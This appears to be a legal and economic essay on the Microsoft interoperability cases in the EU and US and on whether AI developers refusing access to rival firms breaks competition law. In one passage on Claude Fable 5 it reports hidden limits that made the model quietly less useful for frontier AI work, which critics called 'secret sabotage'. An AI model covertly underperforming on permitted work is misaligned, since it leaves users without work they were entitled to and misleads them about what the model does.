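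Keeping the technology secret was Microsoft's unilateral business decision, and a company could not escape the law on abuse by pointing to its own choice. Microsoft had also already benefited from the secrecy, because the court had treated its secrets as intellectual property and required exceptional circumstances before ordering disclosure. Microsoft could not then use the same secrecy to argue that those circumstances were absent.

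The information was valuable to rival server makers because they could not compete without it. If value were a defence for a refusal, it would be strongest when the refusal did most harm to competition.

In its third answer, the court compared secrets with patents. An inventor who applies for a patent has to publish the invention, and may still have to license it in exceptional circumstances. The court saw no reason to give secret technology more protection than patented technology.

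Microsoft's claim to innovation also failed. Every patent requires an invention and every copyright requires an original work, so the strict test already protected innovation.

The comparison with patents has a weakness, because a secret may be lost for good once enough people know it, whereas a patent remains in force after its owner has to license it. Microsoft disputed the Commission's view that disclosing a secret does less damage than a compulsory patent licence. The court gave three answers, but none of them addressed this difference. Confidentiality terms give only partial protection, as the Samba agreement later showed.

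### Why the incentive argument failed

Microsoft's argument about incentives was better than its argument about secrecy. A company that has to share the results of its research may do less of it, and rivals may wait for a licence instead of developing their own technology. The court did not reject this argument in principle, but held that Microsoft had to support it with evidence and had offered only "vague, general and theoretical arguments". In its October 2003 response to the Commission, Microsoft had asserted that disclosure would eliminate future incentives to invest in intellectual property, without specifying which technologies or products it meant.

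The Commission had written that, on balance, the benefit to innovation across the industry outweighed any harm to Microsoft's incentives. Microsoft objected that this was a new test whose result no dominant company could predict. The court held that Microsoft had misread a single sentence, and that the Commission had rejected Microsoft's argument on the facts rather than by weighing one effect against the other. The court therefore did not have to decide how much lost innovation would justify a refusal.

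Microsoft's secrecy argument failed mainly because of three facts. The most important was that rivals could not use the specifications to clone Windows, as Microsoft conceded. The specifications described how servers exchanged messages, not how Microsoft's code produced them, and covered only a small part of the protocols in Windows server systems. The court said rivals would not have wanted to make clones anyway, because a server maker had to offer something different to compete profitably with Microsoft.

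The court found that Microsoft had not proved its claim that it would have to disclose algorithms as well as protocols. Microsoft had argued at the hearing that a rival's server could share records with Microsoft's domain controllers only if it had the same internal logic. But even for Intersite Topology, the one algorithm Microsoft singled out, a rival might need only a general description of the result, and could write its own code to achieve it. The weights of an AI model don't allow the same separation between messages and internal workings, because a competitor that obtained them could run the model itself.

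It also mattered that disclosure of this kind was normal in the software industry. Companies publish interoperability information because it makes their own products more attractive, and nobody in the case claimed that this had weakened their incentives. Microsoft had told the Commission that it had noticed no negative effect from the disclosures under its US settlement. It pointed out that those disclosures were limited to protocols used by PCs and lasted five years, whereas the European order had no end date. The court saw no obvious reason why protocols between servers should be different, but that does not address the difference in duration.

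Finally, Microsoft had disclosed similar information until it was established in the server market. It objected that a 1994 licence to AT&T could not oblige it to license related technology forever. The Commission agreed that ending earlier supply was not an abuse in itself, but treated it as relevant to the refusal. Microsoft had entered the server market while sharing information, which made it harder to argue that sharing would destroy its reason to innovate.

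### The critics and the replies

Andreangeli (2008), in *Case note on T-201/04, Microsoft v Commission, Judgment of 17 September 2007*, considered the court's reading of "new product" far less strict than that in the earlier cases. This is hard to dispute, because almost any competitor can promise a better version of an existing product, so a test based on technical development excludes little except plain copying. The court would reply that the treaty itself mentions technical development, but *IMS Health* had required more.

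Andreangeli also criticised the court for not examining the alternatives to disclosure in enough detail. Microsoft's admission about its five methods weakens this objection, but only if rivals' servers needed to work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. Under that standard, a worse alternative fails by definition, whereas under *IMS Health* an alternative can count even if it is worse than the original. The survey results and falling market shares are the best defence of the Commission's standard, since they suggest that worse alternatives were not keeping rivals in the market.

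The court found no substantial difference between Microsoft's obligation and an earlier precedent, IBM's 1984 undertaking. Andreangeli disagreed, arguing that IBM had to disclose only what others needed to attach compatible products to its computers, while Microsoft had to let rivals' servers take over the central role in a Windows network. Both obligations were limited to interfaces, but Microsoft's allowed rivals to replace one of its own products.

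The case note also set out an economic argument by Pardolesi and Renda. Software companies often compete to create the next standard, and the winner takes most of the market for a generation. The prospect of winning encourages investment, and customers benefit from having a single standard. If the winner has to open its standard, companies may invest less in the next race. Andreangeli thought the court should have examined this argument more closely, but accepted that Microsoft's generic pleas may partly explain why it did not. The argument is weaker for servers than for PCs. Microsoft had won the race for PCs and, on the Commission's findings, was using that position to win the server market, where buyers rated its product lower on reliability and security.

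In *The Microsoft Case*, Madero-Villarejo (2009), then a director in the Commission's competition department speaking in a personal capacity, called it highly misleading to suggest that the judgment would lead to many similar orders. The case had depended on a detailed study of an exceptionally dominant company, Madero-Villarejo argued, and intervention would remain rare. This is a fair description of the judgment, but it does little to help a dominant company know in advance whether it may refuse. If the result depended on so many facts together, the company cannot easily tell which of them would have to be absent for a refusal to be lawful.

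Madero-Villarejo also cited Microsoft's decision to publish its protocols in February 2008 as proof that the Commission had been right about incentives. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said the company was permitting "more innovation around our products". But in the same statement he acknowledged that others might "cannibalize what could have been Microsoft business", and he gave the company's legal obligations as one reason for publishing. The decision shows that Microsoft could tolerate disclosure, but not whether it then spent more or less on developing new protocols.

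Microsoft did not appeal the 2007 judgment, so the Court of Justice never ruled in this case on the wider reading of "new product".

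## Who checked Microsoft's disclosures, and did they help rivals?

Microsoft had no specifications to hand over for many of the protocols. According to *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009), Microsoft had never formally documented the protocols covered by its US settlement, even for its own staff. Its engineers and two outside consultancies had to search the Windows source code to identify the protocols it contained.

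The layout of messages is the easy part of a specification. A company that wants its server to deliver files to Windows PCs also has to know what the server should do if another user has locked the file, what the PC expects if the connection fails halfway, and which messages must come first. Engineers call these behaviours and dependencies. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10.11.2005 imposing a periodic penalty payment* (2005) cites an engineering standard under which a specification should define the response to every kind of input, valid or invalid, in every possible situation. If a protocol is undocumented, someone has to work all this out from the code.

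### What the first documents lacked

In October 2004 Microsoft argued that the decision did not require it to give the Commission its documentation, but it did so in December. The Commission's technical consultants, a firm called OTR, reported on the documentation in June 2005 and again in September. They found that it listed messages but mostly left out when a machine should send them and what effect they would have. Readers had to guess the order from the names, for instance by assuming that a message with "REQUEST" in its name came before one with "REPLY". The documentation also referred to Microsoft programming routines without explaining them, and did not show which version of a protocol belonged to which version of Windows.

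OTR concluded that a competitor would still have to reverse engineer the missing parts by experimenting on working Windows machines.

Four companies that had examined the documents under evaluation agreements told the Commission much the same. One called the documents a "bag of nails and loose parts" without a blueprint. Unlike OTR, these companies had an interest in complaining. OTR noted that Microsoft had documented CIFS, its older file-sharing protocol, to a higher standard, so Microsoft evidently knew how to write a better specification.

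Microsoft's terms had at first been stricter than the three-day evaluation these companies used. A company had eight hours to read the documents, and the engineers who read them could not work on communications protocols for a year. Microsoft later offered a thirty-day alternative, which also came with a ban.

### Penalties by the day

The Commission held off enforcing the order in June 2004, while Microsoft asked the Court of First Instance to suspend it. The court refused in December 2004. On 10 November 2005 the Commission gave Microsoft until 15 December to comply fully, and threatened a penalty of €2 million a day after that. It complained that the documentation was inadequate and the price was unreasonable.

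In July 2006 the European Commission set the penalty for the documentation at €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for the 187 days from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006. It left open a further penalty for the prices, and raised the maximum penalty to €3 million a day from 1 August.

In February 2008 the Commission penalised Microsoft €899 million for the prices it had charged over 488 days, ending the day before it introduced its €10,000 flat fee in October 2007. The law firm Mallesons quotes the competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, as saying that in fifty years the Commission had never before had to fine a company for defying an antitrust decision. The General Court reduced the amount to €860 million in 2012. Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012) explained that the court took into account that the Commission had allowed Microsoft to restrict the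 distribution of open-source products until 17 September 2007.

Even after the reduction, the two penalties came to €1.14 billion, more than twice the original fine. Microsoft could still afford this. The Express Tribune put the 2008 penalty at just over 2% of the company's annual revenue. The daily penalties did not quickly bring prices down to a level the Commission would accept. Microsoft cut its prices several times while the penalties were mounting, but did not introduce the flat fee until five weeks after it lost its case in September 2007, so the judgment may have mattered more than the penalties.

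### Why the court annulled the trustee's powers

Commission officials could not judge thousands of pages of protocol documentation by themselves. The 2004 decision therefore provided for a monitoring trustee, whom the Commission would choose from a list Microsoft drew up. In October 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist.

On paper the trustee had wide powers. He could give an opinion on whether Microsoft was complying, either on his own initiative or at the request of the Commission or a third party. Microsoft had to give him access to its documents, premises, employees and the source code of the relevant products. It also had to pay him and cover all his costs.

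In September 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the trustee arrangements but upheld the rest of the order. It held that the Commission could not make Microsoft grant a trustee powers that the Commission itself had no authority to give a third party. The trustee could investigate independently of the Commission, with no time limit, which went far beyond the role of an expert adviser. EU law also had no provision allowing the Commission to charge a company for the cost of monitoring it.

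The Commission could still appoint an expert at its own expense and share with him any information it had obtained through its own powers. It continued to use the trustee's work in this way, and in its pricing decision of February 2008, five months after the judgment, it relied heavily on his review of Microsoft's claims to innovation. In March 2009 the Commission decided it no longer needed a full-time trustee and would consult technical experts when necessary.

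An adviser of this kind works more slowly than the trustee the Commission had planned. If a rival reported that a protocol did not behave as documented, the trustee could have gone directly to the Microsoft engineer responsible or looked at the code. An adviser has to wait for the Commission to ask Microsoft and pass on the answer. The court objected that no law gave the Commission these powers, but it did not rule that source code was too secret for an outside expert to see. Legislation can supply the missing powers, as EU lawmakers have since done for evaluations of general-purpose AI models.

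### The American decree

In the United States, an outside committee did get access to Microsoft's source code. The federal government and a group of states had sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its monopoly in PC operating systems. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, mainly by obstructing Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java technologies. Both were middleware, software that other programs can run on. If developers wrote for middleware, their programs could run on any operating system that supported it, and customers would have less reason to buy Windows.

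Microsoft settled with the federal government and some of the states. In November 2002 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement and imposed very similar terms in favour of the states that had refused to settle. Section III.E of the settlement required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with Microsoft's servers. This was meant to help rival servers become a platform for applications, as middleware could have done, which might weaken Microsoft's monopoly on PC operating systems. Nobody had proved that Microsoft had used these protocols to exclude competitors, and the judge acknowledged that the provision concerned future threats. The European order, by contrast, was a response to a proven abuse and aimed only at competition between servers.

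The settlement created a Technical Committee of three software experts. Microsoft and the plaintiffs each chose one member, and those two chose the third. The committee could investigate complaints, obtain information from Microsoft and study the Windows source code, all at Microsoft's expense. These powers resembled those of the European trustee but had a firmer legal basis, because Microsoft had agreed to them and a court had approved the agreement. The committee was independent of Microsoft but not neutral, since it worked for the plaintiffs. The states that had refused to settle had opposed a committee, but they later hired their own expert, Craig Hunt, who worked alongside it.

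### From 5,000 pages to 25,000

Microsoft began offering licences in August 2002, with about 5,000 pages of documentation. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008), about ten technical writers had produced the documentation in nine months. The plaintiffs first focused on the licences' price and terms. In January and April 2004 they reported complaints that the documentation was incomplete, and the Technical Committee began to investigate.

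The committee's engineers tested the documentation by writing a prototype of each protocol from it. Whenever they ran into a problem, they logged a defect and gave it a priority level. This was a more demanding test than reading the documents, because a wrong value that a reader would overlook, such as 48 instead of 49 in the SMB2 read request, could make a prototype fail.

Meanwhile, Microsoft worked on a project called Troika, which included software to decode the protocols in live network traffic. It fell ten months behind schedule, and Microsoft admitted that it had not understood how large and complex the job was. In February 2006 Microsoft offered licensees its source code, and the committee began using the code to resolve defects itself, but the number of unresolved defects kept rising.

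That spring Microsoft put a senior vice president, Robert Muglia, in charge of the documentation. He concluded that fixing defects one at a time would not make it satisfactory, so Microsoft rewrote much of it, this time for readers with limited knowledge of Windows. The new version ran to more than 25,000 pages. In February 2007 an internal audit found protocols that Microsoft had left out. One consultancy then checked the audit, while another developed automated searches of the source code to look for other omissions.

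Microsoft had ten people working on the documentation in July 2003, 83 in March 2006 and more than 210 in May 2006. By January 2008 there were about 630, although this figure included people working on the documents for the European order.

The decree was supposed to end in November 2007. In 2006 the parties agreed to extend section III.E by two years, to November 2009. In January 2008 the judge extended most of the other provisions to the same date, which several states had requested and the federal government had opposed. In 2009 the parties agreed to another 18 months, and the decree expired in May 2011.

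### How good did the documents have to be?

Kollar-Kotelly wrote in January 2008 that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied with Section III.E." She praised the company for its cooperation and said the extension was not a sanction. But she held it responsible for the delay because the better documents did not depend on new technology, and Microsoft could have written them at the start if it had assigned enough people. Her standard was "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable" documentation, and more than 900 defects were still open.

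Page and Childers agreed that the documents should be complete, accurate and usable, but thought the judge and the plaintiffs were demanding near perfection. A software company decides what its customers need, sets a release date and accepts that the first version will have faults. The Technical Committee had no such deadline and its engineers were not customers, so they could spend months on a feature that no developer wanted. The plaintiffs decided when the documentation was good enough, but Microsoft paid for the work, so they had little reason to stop asking for improvements.

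Developers who used the documents reported far fewer problems. In June 2008 only twelve of the open defects had come from licensees. Microsoft also said, and the plaintiffs did not dispute, that it knew of no licensee that had been unable to use a protocol because of flaws in the documentation. In a shorter article, *Section 2 Symposium*, Page (2009) called the process "Kafkaesque" and said it was no surprise if dozens of engineers assigned to find faults in 25,000 pages found them.

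The final months of the decree support part of this criticism. The committee had to stop submitting defects on 1 January 2011, so its staff worked overtime in December to finish their review. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011), the staff logged 5,469 defects that month, and the total outstanding rose from 1,719 to 7,071. Licensees accounted for 16 new defects. The plaintiffs explained that the committee had read more pages and found about as many defects per page as before, so the documents had not become worse. The number of open defects was therefore a poor measure of Microsoft's compliance, because it depended so much on how hard the committee was looking.

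The defects may still have been serious. The committee gave all but 440 of its 6,847 open defects one of the two highest priorities, though it was judging the importance of its own findings. The low number of complaints from licensees is also not strong evidence that the documents were good, because a company that looked at them and gave up would never have become a licensee. The four companies that examined the European documents in 2005 said they could not build suitable products from them.

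In October 2007 the European Commission adopted a more practical standard, accepting that the information was complete and accurate enough for "a software development project" to be based on it, provided that Microsoft kept correcting and updating it. Page and Childers saw this as close to their own proposal to judge Microsoft by how well it dealt with actual developers' problems. They considered Samba particularly well suited to finding important faults because its whole purpose was to reproduce Microsoft's protocols.

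Their proposal is better for deciding when to stop than for getting usable documents in the first place. Samba did not have access to the documents until December 2007. Before then, few outsiders could make serious use of them, so somebody had to find out whether a programmer could build anything from them. The committee's prototypes were a good way to do this. Once Samba's developers were working from the documents and could report problems directly to Microsoft, there was much less reason to test every page.

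### Did the American decree open the PC market?

Microsoft's effort grew much faster than the number of companies that benefited from it. The table combines figures from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Page and Childers, and the US Department of Justice.

| Date | Microsoft staff working on the documentation | Licensees | Licensees shipping products |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 10 | 4 | No figure given |
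| Early 2008 | 630 | 47 | 16 |
| January 2011 | More than 400 | 49 | 24 |

The last row counts only companies that licensed Microsoft's patents, because from February 2008 anyone could read the documents for free. By January 2011 Microsoft had recorded more than 533,000 downloads. This suggests considerable interest, but one developer may download many documents and never build anything.

By early 2008 six companies had licences for general-purpose servers, but none had produced one. All the products on sale performed specific server tasks. Page and Childers thought most developers did not need the protocols, because they could use public internet standards or install their own software on the PC. This is plausible for most applications, but it does not apply to a server that has to take over the central role in a Windows network, which was the European Commission's concern.

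Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, had already concluded that section III.E had failed to open the market for PC operating systems. Windows did face more competition, but from Apple's computers and browser-based applications, neither of which depended on the disclosed protocols. Kollar-Kotelly did not regard the low number of licensees as failure, because the decree was meant to remove obstacles, not to guarantee a particular result. She expected better documentation to attract more licensees and add to the competition from the web. There is little sign that it did either to any great extent.

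### What happened to rival servers?

The clearest benefit came from Samba. Its earlier versions could act as a domain controller only in the style of Windows NT, the system that Microsoft had replaced with Active Directory in 2000. In December 2012 the developers released Samba 4.0, the first free software that could serve as an Active Directory domain controller. In their announcement they credited Microsoft's official documentation and its engineers' help with testing. Companies could now run a Windows office network without a Windows server to manage it, and other suppliers, including the German company Univention, built products on Samba's code.

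The order was only partly responsible for this. Samba's developers had started work on the new version years before they received the documents, using what they could learn from network traffic. Without the documents, they might eventually have produced something similar, though probably later and with more gaps.

The companies that had originally needed the information gained less. Sun settled with Microsoft in April 2004, less than two weeks after the Commission's decision, for almost $2 billion and an agreement to cooperate on technology. Novell received $536 million in a settlement that November and moved its server business from NetWare to Linux. By the time Samba 4.0 appeared, Oracle had bought Sun, and the software company Attachmate had bought Novell. A remedy that arrives several years late cannot restore the market position of the old competitors, though it may help new ones.

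Market shares are weak evidence of the order's effect. In the American proceedings, several states argued that Microsoft had "consolidated its hold on the server market" during the decree, but the judge considered this irrelevant because the US case was about PCs. At the end of 2012, according to the market research firm IDC, Windows servers accounted for a little under half of worldwide spending on servers and Linux servers for about a fifth. These figures cover every kind of server, including those that run websites and scientific calculations. Linux grew strongly in such uses, where a server does not need to manage office PCs and Microsoft's protocols hardly matter, so neither its growth nor Microsoft's continued lead shows whether the order worked.

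Economists have studied Microsoft's reasons for withholding the information more closely than the effect of making it disclose. Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen (2018), in *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability*, used sales data to estimate how demand for PCs and demand for servers affected each other. If Microsoft makes rivals' servers work badly with Windows, it loses some PC sales because some customers find a Windows PC less useful. But it also gains server sales, and can earn more from customers who value computing highly but whom it cannot charge a higher price for the PC alone. They estimated that Microsoft had an incentive to reduce interoperability, and that the incentive was especially strong around 2000.

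This supports the Commission's account of why Microsoft refused Sun's request, but it does not show how many customers chose a rival server because of the disclosures, or how much they saved. To estimate either, economists would have to compare the actual market with one in which Microsoft had kept the protocols secret, while allowing for the growth of Linux and the move to web applications.

The documentation is much easier to trace to the legal action, since Microsoft improved its early documents only after long pressure from regulators. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from Europe and how much from the United States, because the two programmes covered many of the same protocols and by 2008 Microsoft was counting the staff for both together.

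## Would an AI developer that refused to serve rivals break competition law?

Sun needed documents that Microsoft withheld, whereas AI developers usually publish the documentation for their APIs. Many competing services also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can often switch models by changing the web address and model name. Access to the service itself, however, is scarce. A company that wants to build on a closed model needs an account, enough capacity, a price it can afford and permission for its intended use, and the developer can refuse any of these.

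### What developers have refused

OpenAI and Anthropic let businesses build products on their models, but refuse in their standard contracts to let customers use the service to develop competing models.

Other refusals target particular companies. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal published by Vanderbilt University's policy centre, describes what happened to Windsurf, a start-up whose AI coding assistant used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off its access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships", and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its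 own coding assistant, Claude Code. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up bought the rest of the company. In January 2026 Anthropic also stopped xAI, a competing developer, from using Claude as a customer of the coding tool Cursor, which was itself a customer of Anthropic.

A developer can also serve a rival badly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with hidden limits that made it less useful for work on advanced language models, such as building training pipelines or designing chips. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*. Critics called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the release,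 according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). It then made the limits visible but kept them. Bu Shuqing of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that Anthropic still refused flagged requests and said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from creating serious security risks.

Anthropic refused access more broadly when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at hacking, Anthropic gave it to the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing and withheld it from almost everyone else, whether or not they competed with Anthropic.

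### Is any developer dominant?

Article 102 applies only to dominant companies. On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first guidelines on unlawful exclusion of competitors by such companies, and it has since withdrawn its 2009 enforcement guidance, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The guidelines mostly restate the case law and do not bind the courts. White & Case, in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, considers them a middle course between a stricter 2024 draft and the older, more economics-based approach. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, complains that they still leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful.

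The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) treat a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance in all but exceptional cases. Below 40%, dominance is generally unlikely, though the Commission may still find it if customers depend on the company or if its competitors are seriously short of capacity.

Anthropic was at the lower threshold in 2025. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023. A company that loses nearly half its share in two years is hardly acting independently of its competitors, which is how EU law defines dominance. The Commission also accepts that a high share is weaker evidence of dominance in fast-growing markets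 with short innovation cycles, because it may not last.

A narrower market would make dominance easier to find. In AI coding, the three leading models together held 86% of the market. But to treat a single model as its own market, the Commission would have to show that customers would not switch to another model if the price rose. Windsurf lets its users choose from more than 20 models, which suggests that many would switch.

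Training a leading model is expensive, so a new competitor cannot easily enter. Küsters and Kullas (2026) found in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* that computing power was still the most significant bottleneck, even though the use of open models had increased dramatically. The Commission lists computing power and large, high-quality datasets among the possible barriers to entry. Stucke and Ezrachi warn in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open is much easier than reopening it, and that authorities noticed too late that search and social networks were tipping towards a few companies.

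Ramzanali and Rajan add that a series of short-lived leaders could do as much harm as one permanent monopolist, because each leader, while ahead, could cut off the companies that depended on it. The concern is reasonable, but it is a better argument for new legislation than for a finding of dominance, which normally requires lasting market power.

The Commission can also find that several companies are dominant together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of API spending, and their customers could face similar restrictions from each of them. But unless the companies have formal links, the Commission would have to show that they coordinate tacitly. They would have to be able to settle on common terms, notice when one of them departed from those terms, punish it, and withstand pressure from customers and other competitors. Similar contracts are not enough to prove tacit coordination,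 and the large shifts in market share are evidence against it.

### Could a rival manage with another model?

If a developer were dominant, the next question would be whether rivals could do without its model. The traditional test for a refusal to supply applies to an input that a company developed solely for its own use. As in the Microsoft case, the input must be indispensable, so even a less advantageous substitute normally defeats the claim, and the refusal must be capable of eliminating all effective competition from the company that requested the input.

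Most companies that were refused access to an AI model would fail this test, because they could turn to another leading developer or run an open-weight model themselves. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Windsurf's loss of users shows that Claude was valuable to it, but doesn't show that it needed Claude to compete.

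Microsoft's rivals needed their servers to work well with Windows because their customers already had Windows PCs. By contrast, a website that uses an AI model to translate hotel reviews can switch to another model overnight, and its visitors will notice only if the translations get better or worse.

Three months may still matter to a company whose customers compare its answers directly with a competitor's. In the Microsoft case, the court accepted that rivals' servers needed to be on an equal footing with Microsoft's own. But the issue there was compatibility, and a competitor's component is not indispensable just because it is better.

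A rival would have a stronger case if the developer's model could do something that no other model could. In April 2026 a security company might have argued this about Mythos Preview. It would have had to show that it could not stay in business using the models available to it, and that other developers would not soon catch up. Sun waited more than five years for a decision on its complaint, and competitors could probably match almost any lead in AI in that much time.

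Where intellectual property is involved, the refusal must also limit technical development by preventing a new product that consumers might want and the dominant company does not offer. A developer that wanted a rival's outputs to train a similar chatbot would probably fail this condition, because the Commission excludes companies that essentially want to duplicate the owner's product. The developer of a coding tool with its own features would have a better chance. The condition looks stricter than the one Microsoft faced, when it was enough that rivals might develop better versions of an existing product. But the difference may be small, because the new product is allowed to compete with the dominant company's own and the Commission cites the Microsoft judgment in support of its wording.

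Safety auditors gain little from these rules, because a complaint about a refusal to supply normally comes from a company that competes, or could compete, with the dominant one. An auditor wants to examine the model and usually sells no competing product.

### The Android Auto judgment

Since February 2025, a company has not always had to show that it cannot manage without access. The change came from a dispute between Enel X and Google. Enel X, which managed more than 60% of Italy's charging stations for electric cars, launched JuicePass in 2018, an app that let drivers find and reserve a charging station. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, the system that shows smartphone apps on a car's built-in screen. Developers adapt their apps to Android Auto with Google's templates, which at the time covered only media and messaging apps. Google refused to create one for JuicePass,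 and later cited security and the need to allocate its resources sensibly. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google mainly argued that JuicePass did not need Android Auto. More drivers were using the app, and competing apps had also grown without access.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the strict test protects a company's freedom of contract, its property and its incentive to invest. It held that these reasons do not justify requiring indispensability when the company has developed a platform for others to use as well as itself. A refusal can then be an abuse if access would make the other company's app more attractive to consumers, even if the app can survive without it. The growth of JuicePass did not by itself rule out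 an abuse, because the refusal might still have hindered competition.

Google could justify its refusal if no suitable template existed and creating one would be technically impossible or would threaten the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it had to create the template within a reasonable period, though it could ask for appropriate payment. The Italian appeal court later confirmed the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

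The judgment relaxed the indispensability requirement but still applies only to dominant companies. The competition lawyer Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, whose commentary PYMNTS summarised, thinks the judgment's full reach will become clear only through later cases.

### Is a public API a platform for others?

A developer that sells API access has clearly not kept its model for itself, since it publishes documentation and invites businesses to build on the model for a fee. Under the 2026 guidelines, a dominant company may be abusing its position if it develops an input for third parties and then refuses to let some of them use it. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf fits this description closely, except that Anthropic may not have been dominant.

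Developers could reply that they also trained their models for their own chatbots. But Google's own apps run on Android Auto, and the court asked only whether Google had developed the platform solely for its own business. Developers could also point out that a model does much more for an app than Android Auto did for JuicePass. Enel X wanted to display a finished app on another screen, whereas a coding assistant may depend on the model for nearly everything it does. An order to supply would therefore be more intrusive, though a refusal would also be more harmful.

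Whether a developer can limit the purpose of access is harder to decide. Android Auto was open only to two kinds of app, and the court held that Google might have to admit a third, so listing the permitted uses in a contract is not a complete defence. But JuicePass would have made Android Auto more useful to drivers, whereas a company that uses a model's outputs to train a replacement takes customers from the model itself, and the developer may invest less as a result. The judgment probably protects companies that build applications on a public API, but it gives much weaker support to those that want to build a competing model.

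The judgment could also have the perverse effect of leading some developers to keep more of their models to themselves. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use would be protected by the strict test, while one that sells access would have a wider duty to supply. The revenue from selling access is a strong reason not to withhold a model, but a weaker one when the model gives the developer's own products a large advantage.

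A company that loses access it already had may not need to rely on the Android Auto judgment. Under a line of cases that began with the raw-material dispute of 1974, a dominant company may commit an abuse if it cuts off an existing customer that competes with it and whose orders are normal. Kaplan's explanation would probably not have justified cutting off such a customer, because a dominant company cannot rely on its commercial interests alone. A shortage of computing capacity might have justified it, but Anthropic would have had to prove the shortage.

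### Safety as a reason to refuse

A dominant company can defend a refusal to serve rivals if it proves that the refusal is necessary for security, that the harm to competition is proportionate, and that no less restrictive measure would work. When Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried to justify excluding other companies' nails by claiming that they were dangerous, the EU court held that it was not a dominant company's job to regulate the safety of other companies' products.

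An AI developer is in a better position than Hilti to justify a refusal on safety grounds, because the danger comes from its own product. The restrictions on Mythos Preview would be relatively easy to defend, since they applied to nearly everyone and concerned a specific ability to cause harm.

Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 would be harder to defend because they affected the kind of work competitors do. If the aim was to stop foreign adversaries, a regulator would ask whether checking customers' identities would have been enough. Anthropic could reply that adversaries might use respectable companies as fronts. The low share of traffic affected would not help Anthropic much, because very few organisations build advanced models, and they are the ones that could compete with it.

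A refusal ordered by a government is different because Article 102 covers a company's own choices, not conduct that legislation forces on it. In June 2026 the United States told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. A developer that did no more than obey such an order would have a strong defence, even if the order harmed competition more than any of the developer's own decisions.

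### American law after Trinko

American law gives rivals less help. The US Supreme Court decided *Verizon v. Trinko* in January 2004, two months before the Commission's Microsoft decision. A statute required Verizon, a telephone company, to open its local network to competitors. A customer of one competitor sued under antitrust law because Verizon had handled competitors' orders badly. The court rejected the claim, holding that even a monopolist can normally choose whom it deals with. It feared that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms, which they are poorly suited to do.

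The court left room for a narrow exception from a 1985 case. In that case, a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, withdrew from a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. It had given up profitable sales, which suggested that it wanted to harm the rival. Verizon, by contrast, had never sold the disputed services voluntarily.

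Windsurf's situation partly resembles the Aspen Skiing case, since Anthropic stopped selling to an existing customer. But if Anthropic was short of computing capacity, it could have sold the same capacity to someone else and lost nothing. Windsurf would also have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, which American courts rarely find at a market share of 40%.

In June 2021 a federal judge, James Boasberg, relied on *Trinko* to hold that a policy like Facebook's, of denying competing apps access to its APIs, was generally lawful. He accepted that cutting off apps that already had access might be unlawful, but Facebook had done this in 2013, too long ago for the injunction the government wanted. Under this approach, an American company in Enel X's position, asking for access it had never had, would have almost no claim.

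### A neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to pass a law that would not require proof of dominance. Their draft would prohibit "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to new versions of a model. They adapted the wording from a 1934 law on telephone and telegraph companies. The rule would also apply when the developer owned or had invested in one of the customers. A developer could still sell faster or more reliable service at a higher price, but could not reserve it for its own coding tool.

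The draft also bans some specific practices. A developer could not:

- bundle a model with a product that customers do not need in order to use it;
- favour affiliated companies when computing capacity is short;
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and refusals.

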